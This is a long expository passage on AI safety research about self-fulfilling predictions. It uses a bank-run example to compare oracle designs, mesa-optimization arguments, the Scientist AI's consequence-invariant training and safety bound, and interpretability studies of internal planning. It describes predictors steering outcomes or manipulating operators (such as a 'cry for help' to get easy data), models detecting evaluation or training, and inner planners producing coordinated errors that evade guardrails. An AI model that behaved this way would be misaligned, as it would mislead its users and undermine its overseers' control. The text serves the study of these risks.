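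Making a predictor care only about the current question would still not solve the bank problem, because the forecast affects the very outcome it predicts. Rubi and Johannes suggest that fixed points will usually look acceptable to the people who hear them, since people tend not to take actions they expect to end badly. They recognise an exception when expecting a bad outcome gives each person a reason to help cause it, as when investors sell because they expect prices to fall. A bank run has the same structure.

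### Blindness to consequences

Rubi and Johannes prefer a consequence-blind predictor, which ignores every connection between its choice of forecast and the world it is forecasting. It still has to assume something about what the newspaper will publish, and could use a fixed stand-in, such as the output of a simpler forecasting program. If the stand-in is 0.3, the predictor forecasts 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.34. Once the newspaper publishes that figure, the true chance is about 0.37. The forecast is slightly wrong, but in the predictor's calculation no forecast scores better by causing or preventing a run, because the stand-in doesn't change with the forecast.

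Stuart Armstrong's older proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. To train the predictor, operators hide a small random fraction of its answers until the outcomes are known, and update it only on those. Rubi and Johannes object that people who want an answer will ask again in different words. The public may then learn the hidden forecast from another query, and the forecast will influence the outcome.

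The method also breaks down when there is more than one predictor. Suppose two companies each have one, and each predictor computes its forecast as if the public will see only the other's. The first then forecasts 0.1 plus 0.8 times the second's forecast, and the second does the same with the first's. These forecasts are consistent only if both are 0.5, the fixed point that hiding the answers was supposed to avoid. Asking about a world in which the predictor doesn't exist has a similar problem, because people in that world would probably build another one. One commenter suggests imagining that nobody can ever read any predictor's output. That would remove the reason to build a replacement, but no one can collect training data from such a world.

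Rubi and Johannes warn that a predictor may also consider more than its causal effects. If it treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies will choose, it might accept a worse score now because similar choices by the copies would make its questions easier overall. Such a predictor could take part in a long-term strategy even if it cared only about the current question.

### The self-unaware oracle

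In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (July 2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed removing the predictor's knowledge of itself. The system would build a model of the world in which its own hardware and outputs had no special status. It might learn from the news that an AI project was running on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not identify that project as itself. To get a cure for cancer, users would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. Byrnes argued that a system can't plan to manipulate its users or protect itself if it doesn't represent itself as part of the world.

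Byrnes soon corrected two examples of self-unaware systems. The first draft included any fixed computation from input to output, but a program can compute a fixed function and still contain a description of itself. The draft also included an ideal Bayesian program that searches over all possible predictive algorithms, but Byrnes later noted that the algorithm it selects might not be self-unaware. So a search procedure with no self-model can return a hypothesis that has one, much as a search without goals can return a hypothesis that contains a planner.

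A commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build one. A system that affects the world will predict it better if it models its own effects, so training on prediction may well produce a self-model. Removing all traces of the system from its data looks no easier. Another commenter had worked for a company that anonymised its customers' data to the legal standard but found it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes proposed instead to leave the data alone and use computer security to block the system's access to its own internal workings.

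Two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes dropped the requirement that the system be self-unaware. A system that can't examine itself may predict less well, since it helps to know how one came to believe something. Byrnes also thought a predictor could be safe without self-unawareness under strict conditions. Its developers would choose all the training data in advance and freeze the model after training. The system would only answer questions, and the questions would concern a world without advanced AI.

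According to the argument, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the network after a wrong prediction so that the right answer would have been more probable. It doesn't reward the network for making later data easier to predict. If a strategy for doing so appeared by chance, further training would be as likely to remove it as to keep it. Byrnes later became less confident of this argument and eventually lost enthusiasm for the whole approach.

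### How a predictor might learn to manipulate

The doubts appear in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which Byrnes published later that August. Suppose operators ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. The system learns from experience that its answer determines which articles it is trained on next. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system may answer "hematite" because a clear article fits the expected continuation better. Its answer then depends on the answer's effects, although the system was trained only to predict.

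A commenter replied that a correct calculation doesn't have this flaw. Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. Given the answer, the most probable article might have a probability of one in a million for pyrite and one in 10,000 for hematite. A search for the most probable complete text would choose hematite, because 0.4 × 0.0001 is far greater than 0.6 × 0.000001. But a system that samples from its distribution will answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, because the probabilities of all possible articles given that answer sum to 1. The same mistake of searching for the most probable complete text made exact search return empty translations. It only produced bad output in that case, but it also influences what happens next when answers affect later inputs.

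Byrnes accepted the point for systems with consistent probabilities but expected practical systems to compare a handful of likely stories using imperfect rules of thumb. Many search methods that a predictor might use at run time work this way. The danger is greatest when the search keeps only the best story, and averaging over sampled ones reduces it.

Byrnes also imagined a system that emits a cry for help, expecting its operators to respond by feeding it only zeros, which are easy to predict. The commenter doubted that gradient descent would teach this, because the cry for help is a bad prediction and training would penalise it. In the commenter's view, a network that trains on the results of its own outputs will drift towards a nearby fixed point, which may be strange but won't be the one with the best overall accuracy. Byrnes thought a system could still arrive at the idea through abstract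 reasoning, without having tried it.

### Knowing oneself from the outside

In reply to Demski's story, John Maxwell argued that a predictor needn't have any privileged view of itself. It might learn about its own computation only through observation, as a neuroscientist learns about their own brain. On this view, the Predict-O-Matic would model itself as it models any other machine. A critic answered that training favours simple networks, and that it is simpler for a network that has to predict its own behaviour to reuse the machinery that produces the behaviour than to learn a second copy.

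Maxwell then showed, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, that a predictor can produce fixed points without being aware of itself. Suppose the predictor has learned only that a certain machine's forecasts are always accurate. It builds a story about the future in which someone consults that machine, and revises the story until it is plausible. If the machine in the story forecasts 0.2 but the real chance is 0.26, the story contradicts the machine's record, so the predictor changes the forecast to 0.26. That changes the chance again, and the predictor keeps revising until the two match. The machine could be the predictor itself or one that belongs to a competitor. A beam search can do the same in one pass by starting many stories with different forecasts and dropping those whose forecasts turn out wrong.

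A predictor may also try to simulate itself in detail. The simulated copy then has to simulate another copy, and so on until one runs out of computing power. If the last copy produces no forecast, and depositors react to that as they would to a forecast of 0, the copy above it forecasts 0.1, the next one 0.18, and the tenth 0.45. The nested simulations carry out the consistency loop even though nobody programmed it.

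### Evidence that models can predict themselves

Current language models seem to have at least some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward* (ICLR 2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and it continued to predict itself well after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour with further training. They found the first model's advantage over the second on simple tasks but could not produce it on more complex ones.

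Bengio and colleagues cite newer evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. They also cite a 2026 study by Fornasiere and colleagues, in which language models recognised both dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, and random noise in their internal activations. A model with this ability might be able to tell whether it is in training.

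Predicting features of one's own short answers is much easier than predicting how a published forecast will affect a bank. But given the studies, it is unsafe to assume that a capable predictor will lack a self-model just because nobody gave it one.

### A self-model without a preference

The bank example makes it possible to vary a system's self-model and its way of choosing a report separately.

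| System | Published forecast | True chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the newspaper will publish 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Models its own influence and looks for a consistent forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Models its own influence and looks for the best score | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Has no self-model, but its developers keep whichever version scored best after publication | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 |

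The second system has an exact model of how its forecast affects the outcome and uses it only to make the forecast correct, so a self-model is not enough to make a predictor steer. The last system shows that steering doesn't require a self-model either. Its developers could compare a version that always forecasts 0.5 with one that always forecasts 0, and keep the latter because it has less than half the error. Neither version represents depositors or newspapers, and the preference for a predictable bank comes entirely from the developers' selection rule.

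A self-model makes a preference for good scores more effective. A system that has this preference but no information that anyone reads its forecasts can only try to be accurate. If it learns about its readers, it can compare reports by their effects without further training, even on unfamiliar questions where developers' selection by past scores would give it little guidance. When there are several fixed points, even a system without this preference needs some way to choose among them, and a hidden bias in that choice would never show up as an error.

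### What memory adds

The consistency loop can also run outside the predictor, through published forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a predictor the same question. Each time, the predictor's input includes news of its previous answer, and it takes the public's reaction into account. For the first bank, its successive answers could be 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, approaching 0.5 over many rounds. Two predictors that have no model of themselves but take each other's forecasts as input can produce the same loop.

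A designer can prevent this by making the predictor stateless, so that each answer depends only on the current query. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* similarly suggests restoring the network to an earlier state after it answers and before it receives any input that the answer has influenced. The Predictor in the Scientist AI is stateless, which Bengio and colleagues describe as protection against strategies that need a persistent state. For example, a predictor that had misled the owner about the belt on Monday could not recall on Tuesday which story to keep consistent.

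Statelessness makes it harder for a predictor to coordinate a plan, but doesn't remove its reason for having one. Other things can also serve as memory. A query may include a list of earlier answers, the Scientist AI's Scaffold may supply such a history when it checks for harm, and newspapers keep records. Some manipulation needs no memory. In the example of the daily question, the predictor gave a single false forecast on the first day and never had to remember it.

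### How the Scientist AI would handle its own influence

Bengio and colleagues treat the published answer as an intervention, an event that someone sets from outside. The Predictor estimates the chance of a run if the newspaper were to publish q, which they write as

Q(run | do(publish q))

For the first bank, the correct value is 0.1 + 0.8q. The "do" marks the same difference as between "if the mechanic uses A" and "given that a mechanic used A". A forecast of 0.9 from an informed forecaster is evidence that a bank is weak, but printing the number can't change the bank's past lending. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an intervention on a forecast change only the Predictor's estimates about the future.

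With this distinction, each possible publication has one correct probability, and the Predictor never has to find a fixed point. The requirement also covers search at run time, so the system may simulate what would follow from an answer but may not use the result to revise the Predictor through that answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor how interventions work by setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and including the results in the data.

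The Scaffold then looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

If several forecasts are fixed points, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest estimated risk of harm. For the bank with three fixed points, it would publish 0.1. If there is no fixed point, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. The Scaffold can also predict what would happen if it published nothing. This counterfactual forecast doesn't require training a separate system on hidden answers.

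A final check compares publishing a forecast with withholding it. Suppose the first bank has a 0.2 chance of a run if no forecast appears. Publishing 0.5 raises that chance to 0.5, an increase of 1.39 in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a run divided by the chance of no run. With a limit of 1, the Guardrail would withhold the forecast, even though it is honest and no other forecast is consistent. For the second bank, publishing 0.1 would lower the risk, so the Guardrail would release that forecast.

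These rules move the choice between futures out of the Predictor and into code, where people can see it, but they don't eliminate the choice. A Scaffold that regularly picks the least harmful fixed point is steering the world, and it relies on its designers' definition of harm and on the Predictor's estimates of it. Withholding a prediction can also have effects. If depositors learn that the newspaper stays silent when the news is bad, its silence may start a bank run. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that cases where it carries risks need separate analysis.

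Finding the fixed points may also require a search. For one question, the Scaffold can try all 101 forecasts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For 20 questions whose answers affect one another, there are about 10^40 combinations, and the Scaffold could explore only a small part of them. The search rule and the starting point would then influence which consistent future it found, so an audit has to cover them as well as the final choice.

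## Whether training turns inference search into planning

A Scaffold picks a forecast by rules that anyone can read, but nobody writes the steps a trained network takes between question and answer. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the training objective, and gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters until its answers score well. If searching is a good way to score well, training may produce a network that searches. Such a search is an inner optimizer if it has its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. Designers of a predictor would welcome an internal search over hypotheses, but they need to know whether the same training could also produce a search over answers that scores each answer by its effects.

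### The case for and against internal search

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which defines an optimizer by its internal structure, also gives reasons why training might produce one. The work of finding a good response can happen during training or when the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits, and the network will face N situations that each need a different response. If the network does x bits of search itself in each situation, and training has to spend f(x) bits to produce a network that can do so, the total for each situation is

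(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N situations, while the network's own search works only on the situation it faces. For example, suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x².

| Number of situations | Best amount of internal search | Total bits per situation | Total without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

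With ten situations, nearly all the optimization comes from tuning. With 1,000, the whole training budget is best spent on a network that does its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that nothing learned for one situation helps with another. A general-purpose predictor will mostly get new queries, which favours internal search, but its queries also have a lot in common, which favours tuning.

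Their other main argument is about simplicity. Listing every turn in one long maze takes more space than describing a method for finding a path through any maze. If training favors short descriptions, it may produce a general path-finder even when it uses only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also name conditions that make internal search less likely. A penalty on running time favors shortcuts computed in advance, during training. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that helps only once most of its parts are in place. Search in ordinary code outside the network also reduces the benefit of search inside it. The Scientist AI does some of its search this way, by having the Explainer propose statements and then averaging the results.

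They also argue that a network that predicts people has to represent planning, because people often plan, and that it could reuse that machinery to do some planning itself. A predictor trained only on recorded data may therefore learn to plan because planning makes its predictions more accurate.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputes the simplicity argument. Human programmers like short programs because programmers' time is expensive, but short programs can be slow. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list until it is in order. For ten numbers, that takes 3.6 million shuffles on average, while inserting each number in its place takes at most 45 comparisons. Gradient descent selects for the best use of a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, rather than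 for the shortest program. Every time the network evaluates a candidate and rejects it, it uses computation that it could have put to better use by applying good rules of thumb.

Vendrov accepts that search may still work better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. The argument also doesn't exclude controllers, which pursue a target without comparing candidates. One commenter expects networks to learn many rules of thumb and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov replies that a few steps of gradient descent from a well-chosen starting point would hardly count as search, because the starting point and the error signal would largely determine the result.

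The experiments below are relevant to this disagreement, which is partly about what counts as search. But neither side's argument is specifically about planning. Training favours computation that improves the score, which for a predictor trained on fixed records is accuracy on those records. If internal search helps at all, it will usually be search over explanations. Search over actions will help mainly when the records describe someone choosing between actions.

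### Would planning use up the computation?

In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that planning would use up computation that a predictor needs for accuracy. A network that computed how to influence its users would have less capacity left for diagnosing the machine, so training would favour a network that used all its capacity for the diagnosis. Like Vendrov's argument, this one assumes that computation is limited.

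Training pressure works well against planning that contributes nothing to prediction, but less well against planning that the network already needs to predict people. Training will keep that planning because it improves accuracy, and misusing it takes only the extra computation needed to connect it to the network's own answers. If the connection took a thousandth of the network's computation, removing it would improve accuracy very little, so training might not remove it.

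The budget is also tighter for some queries than for others. A network with 100 layers runs all of them for every question, so it has computation to spare on easy ones. Adding computation in general would relax the budget further.

Bengio and colleagues have another argument that gets stronger as computation grows. Their training objective has a single best solution, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. Near that solution, the network's answers have little room to serve any other purpose, even if the network has enough computation to plan. Having too little computation to plan also protects a predictor, so the doubtful case is a network that has enough capacity to plan but still makes errors that could serve a plan.

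### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues, in their July 2026 paper, approach the problem through what training rewards. In their informal definition, training is consequence-invariant if the objective, the method for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep never favour or penalise a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

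In the bank example, developers who kept whichever version had scored best after publication ended up with one that made bank runs easier to predict. The rule forbids selecting versions this way, but it allows training on questions about consequences, such as how likely a bank run is if the newspaper publishes 0.5. Developers may also add later events to the records when they train again, as long as they treat those events as ordinary evidence.

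Bengio and colleagues suggest building such an objective by dividing the loss into two parts. One scores explanations of the recorded past, and the other scores predictions about the future. The second part uses the explanations but can't change them. For the noisy machine, the records would determine the probability the network assigns to a loose belt. A forecast about tomorrow could use that probability, but training the network to forecast couldn't change the probability to make forecasting easier.

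They also give a formal version of the rule. Imagine a list of every possible world, and rearrange the list without changing the past or any prior probability. For instance, if a mechanic will toss a fair coin tomorrow and nothing depends on the result, the rearrangement σ can exchange the worlds where it lands heads with those where it lands tails. Applying σ to a predictor Q gives a new predictor:

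(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

If σ exchanges heads and tails, and Q gives heads a probability of 0.6, then σQ gives tails a probability of 0.6. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such rearrangement σ. An objective that rewarded predictors for making the coin land heads would not be consequence-invariant, because exchanging heads and tails would change the scores. The training process must have the same symmetry, so an update from Q to Q′ must be as likely as an update from σQ to σQ′.

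The exact posterior satisfies the formal condition for a predictor, which is that Q equals σQ. The proof is short. If D is the recorded data, then

P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

The middle step works because σ leaves the past, including D, unchanged and preserves every prior probability P₀. So a Bayesian with a fair prior can't prefer one of two futures that the prior treats alike. This property doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also has it. A real network will almost certainly break the symmetry through uneven mistakes, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry of the training process, not of every network produced during training.

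### What the symmetry rules out

Their random-walk example illustrates the effect the condition can have. A number starts at 0, and the predictor forecasts a 0.75 chance of an upward step whenever the number is below 20. The predictor's forecasts all come true and keep the number near 20.

Exchanging up and down for every future step turns 10 into −10. A symmetric predictor that forecasts a 0.75 chance of going up from 10 must therefore forecast a 0.25 chance of going up from −10. The steering predictor forecasts 0.75 in both places, so it fails the test. If the number instead moves around a clock face from a random starting position, the condition is stricter because every rotation is a permitted rearrangement. The predictor must then give the same forecast at every position, so it can't steer towards any of them.

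On the straight line, however, the symmetry condition allows some steering. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a predictor that always pulls the number back towards 0 is symmetric. So is one that pulls positive numbers towards 20 and negative numbers towards −20, which would make the number settle near each about half the time. The condition rules out a preference between mirror-image outcomes but still allows the predictor to influence the number strongly.

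Most outcomes that people care about have no obvious mirror image. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, usually have different probabilities and effects, so we can't simply swap them. Bengio and colleagues guarantee many rearrangements at the level of random noise, but the system's queries must also be able to express the rearranged event. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. They also argue, without a full proof, that an objective that rewards preferred futures must break the symmetry. They leave the exact relation between the informal and formal rules to future work.

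### The safety bound

A predictor could still become dangerous by accident on its way to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then group Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors whose answers differ from the posterior by about the same amount overall. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

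P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the share in a band. If the share is one in 100,000 in the worst band and training never raises a band's share more than tenfold, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. If training could raise the share 100,000-fold, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

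In each band, the original dangerous share is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof only averages over the bands, and the average can't exceed this bound. The safety argument therefore depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that require many errors to fit together. In the paper's example, a Guardrail oversees a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since their theorem doesn't assume independence.

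An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. Suppose a Predictor's errors can vary along 1,000 independent directions, only ten of which matter for the harm. If the errors point in a random direction, those ten account for 1% of their squared size on average. The chance that they account for half is below 10^−350.

Both calculations depend on the errors having separate causes. If one random network in a billion contained a single component that lowered all of its harm estimates together, the share of dangerous networks could be one in a billion, however many errors the harm required. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share. A planner inside the network would give the errors a common cause, because one goal could produce thousands of matching errors.

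Ignorance can also be a common cause. The Guardrail compares the estimated risk with and without an answer. A network that has learned nothing may estimate 0.5 in both cases, so the Guardrail would detect no increase and let every answer through. A complicated harm would still require something else to push events towards it, but the chatbot in the example could do that. A loss band full of ignorant networks could therefore make R_shell large. The appendix has a sharper bound that reduces this problem by weighting each band by the probability that training is in it, so high-loss bands hardly matter for a well-trained Predictor.

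### Whether training concentrates on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training receives no signal about danger. They compare a complicated harm to a needle in a haystack, which a process is unlikely to find without feedback on whether it is getting closer. Training can still favour some networks over others in the same loss band because of properties such as the size of their gradients, and these properties might happen to correlate with danger. They accept that the rule doesn't reduce this effect to zero, but they expect it to stay small because a large effect would require training to contain accidental information about a very specific pattern of errors.

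The 2019 arguments for internal search suggest how the effect could be large. Suppose that, among random networks in some low-loss band, one in a trillion contains a planner, and one planner in 1,000 has a harmful goal. The dangerous share is then 10^−15. If gradient descent favours networks that can plan, because planning helps them predict people, perhaps one trained network in ten in that band contains a planner. If one planner in 1,000 still has a harmful goal, the dangerous share is one in 10,000. C_bad is then at least 100 billion, even though training never rewarded the network for the consequences of its outputs.

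These numbers are invented, and the proportion of planners with harmful goals could be far lower, but the example shows that the missing signal is not enough to keep C_bad small. Training produces many intricate patterns that it doesn't reward directly, as by-products of something it does reward. Anyone who relies on the bound needs evidence that harmful planning is not one of these by-products.

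Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to look for such evidence. Researchers could collect networks with the same loss, use a stand-in test to label some as dangerous, and check whether gradients or other properties that affect training predict the labels. If they do, C_bad may be large. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous Predictors directly. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Low-loss bands are hard to sample because a random network is almost never accurate. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that might help.

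They argue that an inner optimizer would either show up in the statements that the Explainer proposes or raise the loss by giving false answers to safety questions. For this reason, they require training to give safety questions a minimum weight. How much the loss rises depends on how selective the inner optimizer is. If safety questions have 1% of the weight, and the network gives false answers to one in 1,000 of them, each adding 1 nat of loss, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary errors.

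The argument also leaves open what algorithm the network learns. The training rule scores only outputs, so two networks with identical outputs get identical scores even if one looks up its answers and the other plans them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red objects, since both earn the same rewards in these mazes. Consequence-invariant training removes one reason a predictor might choose outputs for their effects, but it doesn't determine what a search inside the network will aim at on unfamiliar inputs.

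The bound also assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind the Guardrail. Given that assumption, Bengio and colleagues can offer a simpler result to readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the deployed system approaches a safe one. But that result applies only in the limit, and real systems need an inference search because they are far from it.

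### Networks that carry out inference internally

Experiments can examine which algorithms networks do learn. The clearest results come from small networks and artificial data, where researchers know the right answer.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer can train a small model on the examples in its input while it processes them. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest task, a hidden rule W turned each item into the next one, and every sequence had a new W. To predict well, the network had to infer W from the earlier items.

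With single numbers, the sequence might be 1, 2, 4, where W is multiplication by 2. A learner can start with a guess of Φ = 0 for the multiplier and reduce the squared error

½ (2 − Φ × 1)² + ½ (4 − Φ × 2)²

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The resulting predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, approaching the correct answer of 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step. The network's parameters stay fixed, and Φ exists only in its temporary activity.

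They then found that training produces this solution. A trained one-layer network reached the same error as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. Blending its weights with the weights from the proof hardly changed its accuracy. This is much stronger evidence that the network learned the same solution than similar outputs alone. In a six-layer network, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with little loss of accuracy.

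Deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by also transforming the data so that each step made more progress. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, the error fell with longer input almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of this improved method, which von Oswald and colleagues had tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the networks. The correct next item also became easier to read from the internal activity with each layer, as one would expect if the network was improving its estimate step by step. However, the evidence for these larger networks is limited to matching error curves and activity, and a different algorithm could produce similar patterns.

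*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer network trained on sequences of the same kind learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition. In general, the trained network does not perform ordinary gradient descent on this problem.

A search like this probably meets the 2019 paper's definition of an inner optimizer, and von Oswald and colleagues use that paper's term for it. Its objective is to fit the sequence so far, which doesn't involve steering the world. But it generalised badly in one test. When the input consisted of separate question-and-answer pairs, the network also treated each answer as if it led to the next question, because consecutive items had always been related in training. Its errors rose before they fell. An inner search can therefore keep optimizing an objective that suited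 its training after the task has changed.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer would compute the exact posterior, updating the probability of each state after every symbol. A linear readout recovered these probabilities from the networks' internal activity, including the fractal pattern they form in one of the processes. The activity also held information about more than the next symbol. The readout shows that the information is present, but not that the networks use it.

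*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested how closely a transformer's outputs match the exact posterior. In one task, each sequence had its own secret one-to-one code for 20 symbols, and the network received some pairs before predicting another. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes and only 100,000 training sequences, so the network could not succeed by memorising codes. If 17 outputs have appeared, the correct prediction gives each of the other three a probability of one third. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.0008 nats of the exact posterior on average. On a task that required tracking five hidden states, a similar network came within 0.0001 nats. Simple feedforward networks of comparable size did far worse.

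These results show that training on prediction alone can produce very accurate inference, but not that it produces inference search. Despite the huge number of codes, the code task needs only a list of the outputs already seen, and the hidden-state task needs only five running probabilities. Neither task requires the program to look for a few good combinations, as a machine with 60 interacting parts does. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to step-by-step tasks like these and exclude general Bayesian model selection, the problem named in the title of *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026).

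### Networks that look ahead

The evidence for internal planning comes from networks trained differently. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines the network with a tree search, but they examined the network alone, which picks a move in one pass. Leela played against itself, and the network learned to match the tree search's choices and predict who would win, rather than to predict recorded games.

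A readout could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions that had a single best line of play by Leela's evaluation. To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced its activity at one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity at the squares of certain future moves damaged the choice of the current move unusually badly, so the future move was part of the calculation. Vendrov had been unsure about networks of this type, because they learn to imitate the results of a search. The experiment shows that such a network can learn to look ahead, but not that it compares many lines of play as the tree search does.

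Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found more complete planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their network played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box stuck. It learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game. They found that the network represented the route each box would take and the player's own path. It revised these routes over several internal steps, in a process resembling a search both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares.

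Bush and colleagues tested the plans by writing a different route into the network's activity, and the network followed it. This means the representation of the plan helped cause the moves. The network also did better with extra time to compute before moving, an ability that appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans. These results are strong, but they cover one network playing one game, and that network was rewarded for outcomes, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

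A language model is closer to a predictor. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model internally represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line leading to that word. The chosen ending therefore shaped the words before it.

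This model learned to predict text and was then trained further to be a useful assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage produced the planning. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Bengio and colleagues don't intend to start the Scientist AI's Predictor from an existing language model, which would avoid one possible source of planning machinery, but the Predictor would still have to predict what people write, including poems.

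The rhyme example also shows how small the difference between inference and planning can be in a system that generates text. A good way to infer a poet's next line is to guess the last word from the rhyme and then work out which words might lead up to it. If a system uses the same method to write the line itself, its guess about the last word becomes its choice of that word. The computation could be the same in both cases, and "rabbit" is a plan only because the system's output becomes the poem.

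| Study | Training | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | Prediction alone | Weights for gradient descent could replace trained ones in simplified networks |
| Shai and colleagues | Prediction alone | Internal activity contained the correct probabilities |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Prediction alone | Outputs matched the exact posterior |
| Jenner and colleagues | Search results and game outcomes | Disturbing future moves changed the current move |
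| Bush and colleagues | Rewards for solving puzzles | Writing in a new route changed the moves |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prediction, then further training | Changing the planned rhyme changed the line |

In this set, the networks trained on prediction alone carry out inference, while those with causal evidence of planning all had other training as well. This supports the view that the training signal matters, but only weakly, because the tasks also differed. A network that only has to decode symbols would not be expected to plan. A fairer comparison would train one network to predict expert Sokoban games and another to win them, then apply the same tests to both.

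### Reasoning that leaves no text

All of these experiments required access to the networks' internal activity, and most of the networks were small. For the largest models, people have relied heavily on reading the chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. More of their computation is therefore hidden from readers, and the finding doesn't show whether that computation is inference or planning. The institute adds that other oversight methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

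For the Scientist AI, this makes the Explainer's written statements less reassuring. If a network can solve a hard problem without writing anything down, the statements may describe only part of how it reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal beliefs may never appear in words. For those beliefs, they rely on coordinated errors being rare.

None of the experiments above shows a network reusing an inference loop for planning. To test for this directly, researchers could train a network only to diagnose machines, locate the parts that compare faults, and then train the network further with rewards for successful repairs. They would have to show that the parts that once compared faults had begun to compare repairs. Showing that disabling those parts ruined the choice of repairs wouldn't be enough, because any good planner needs the diagnosis.
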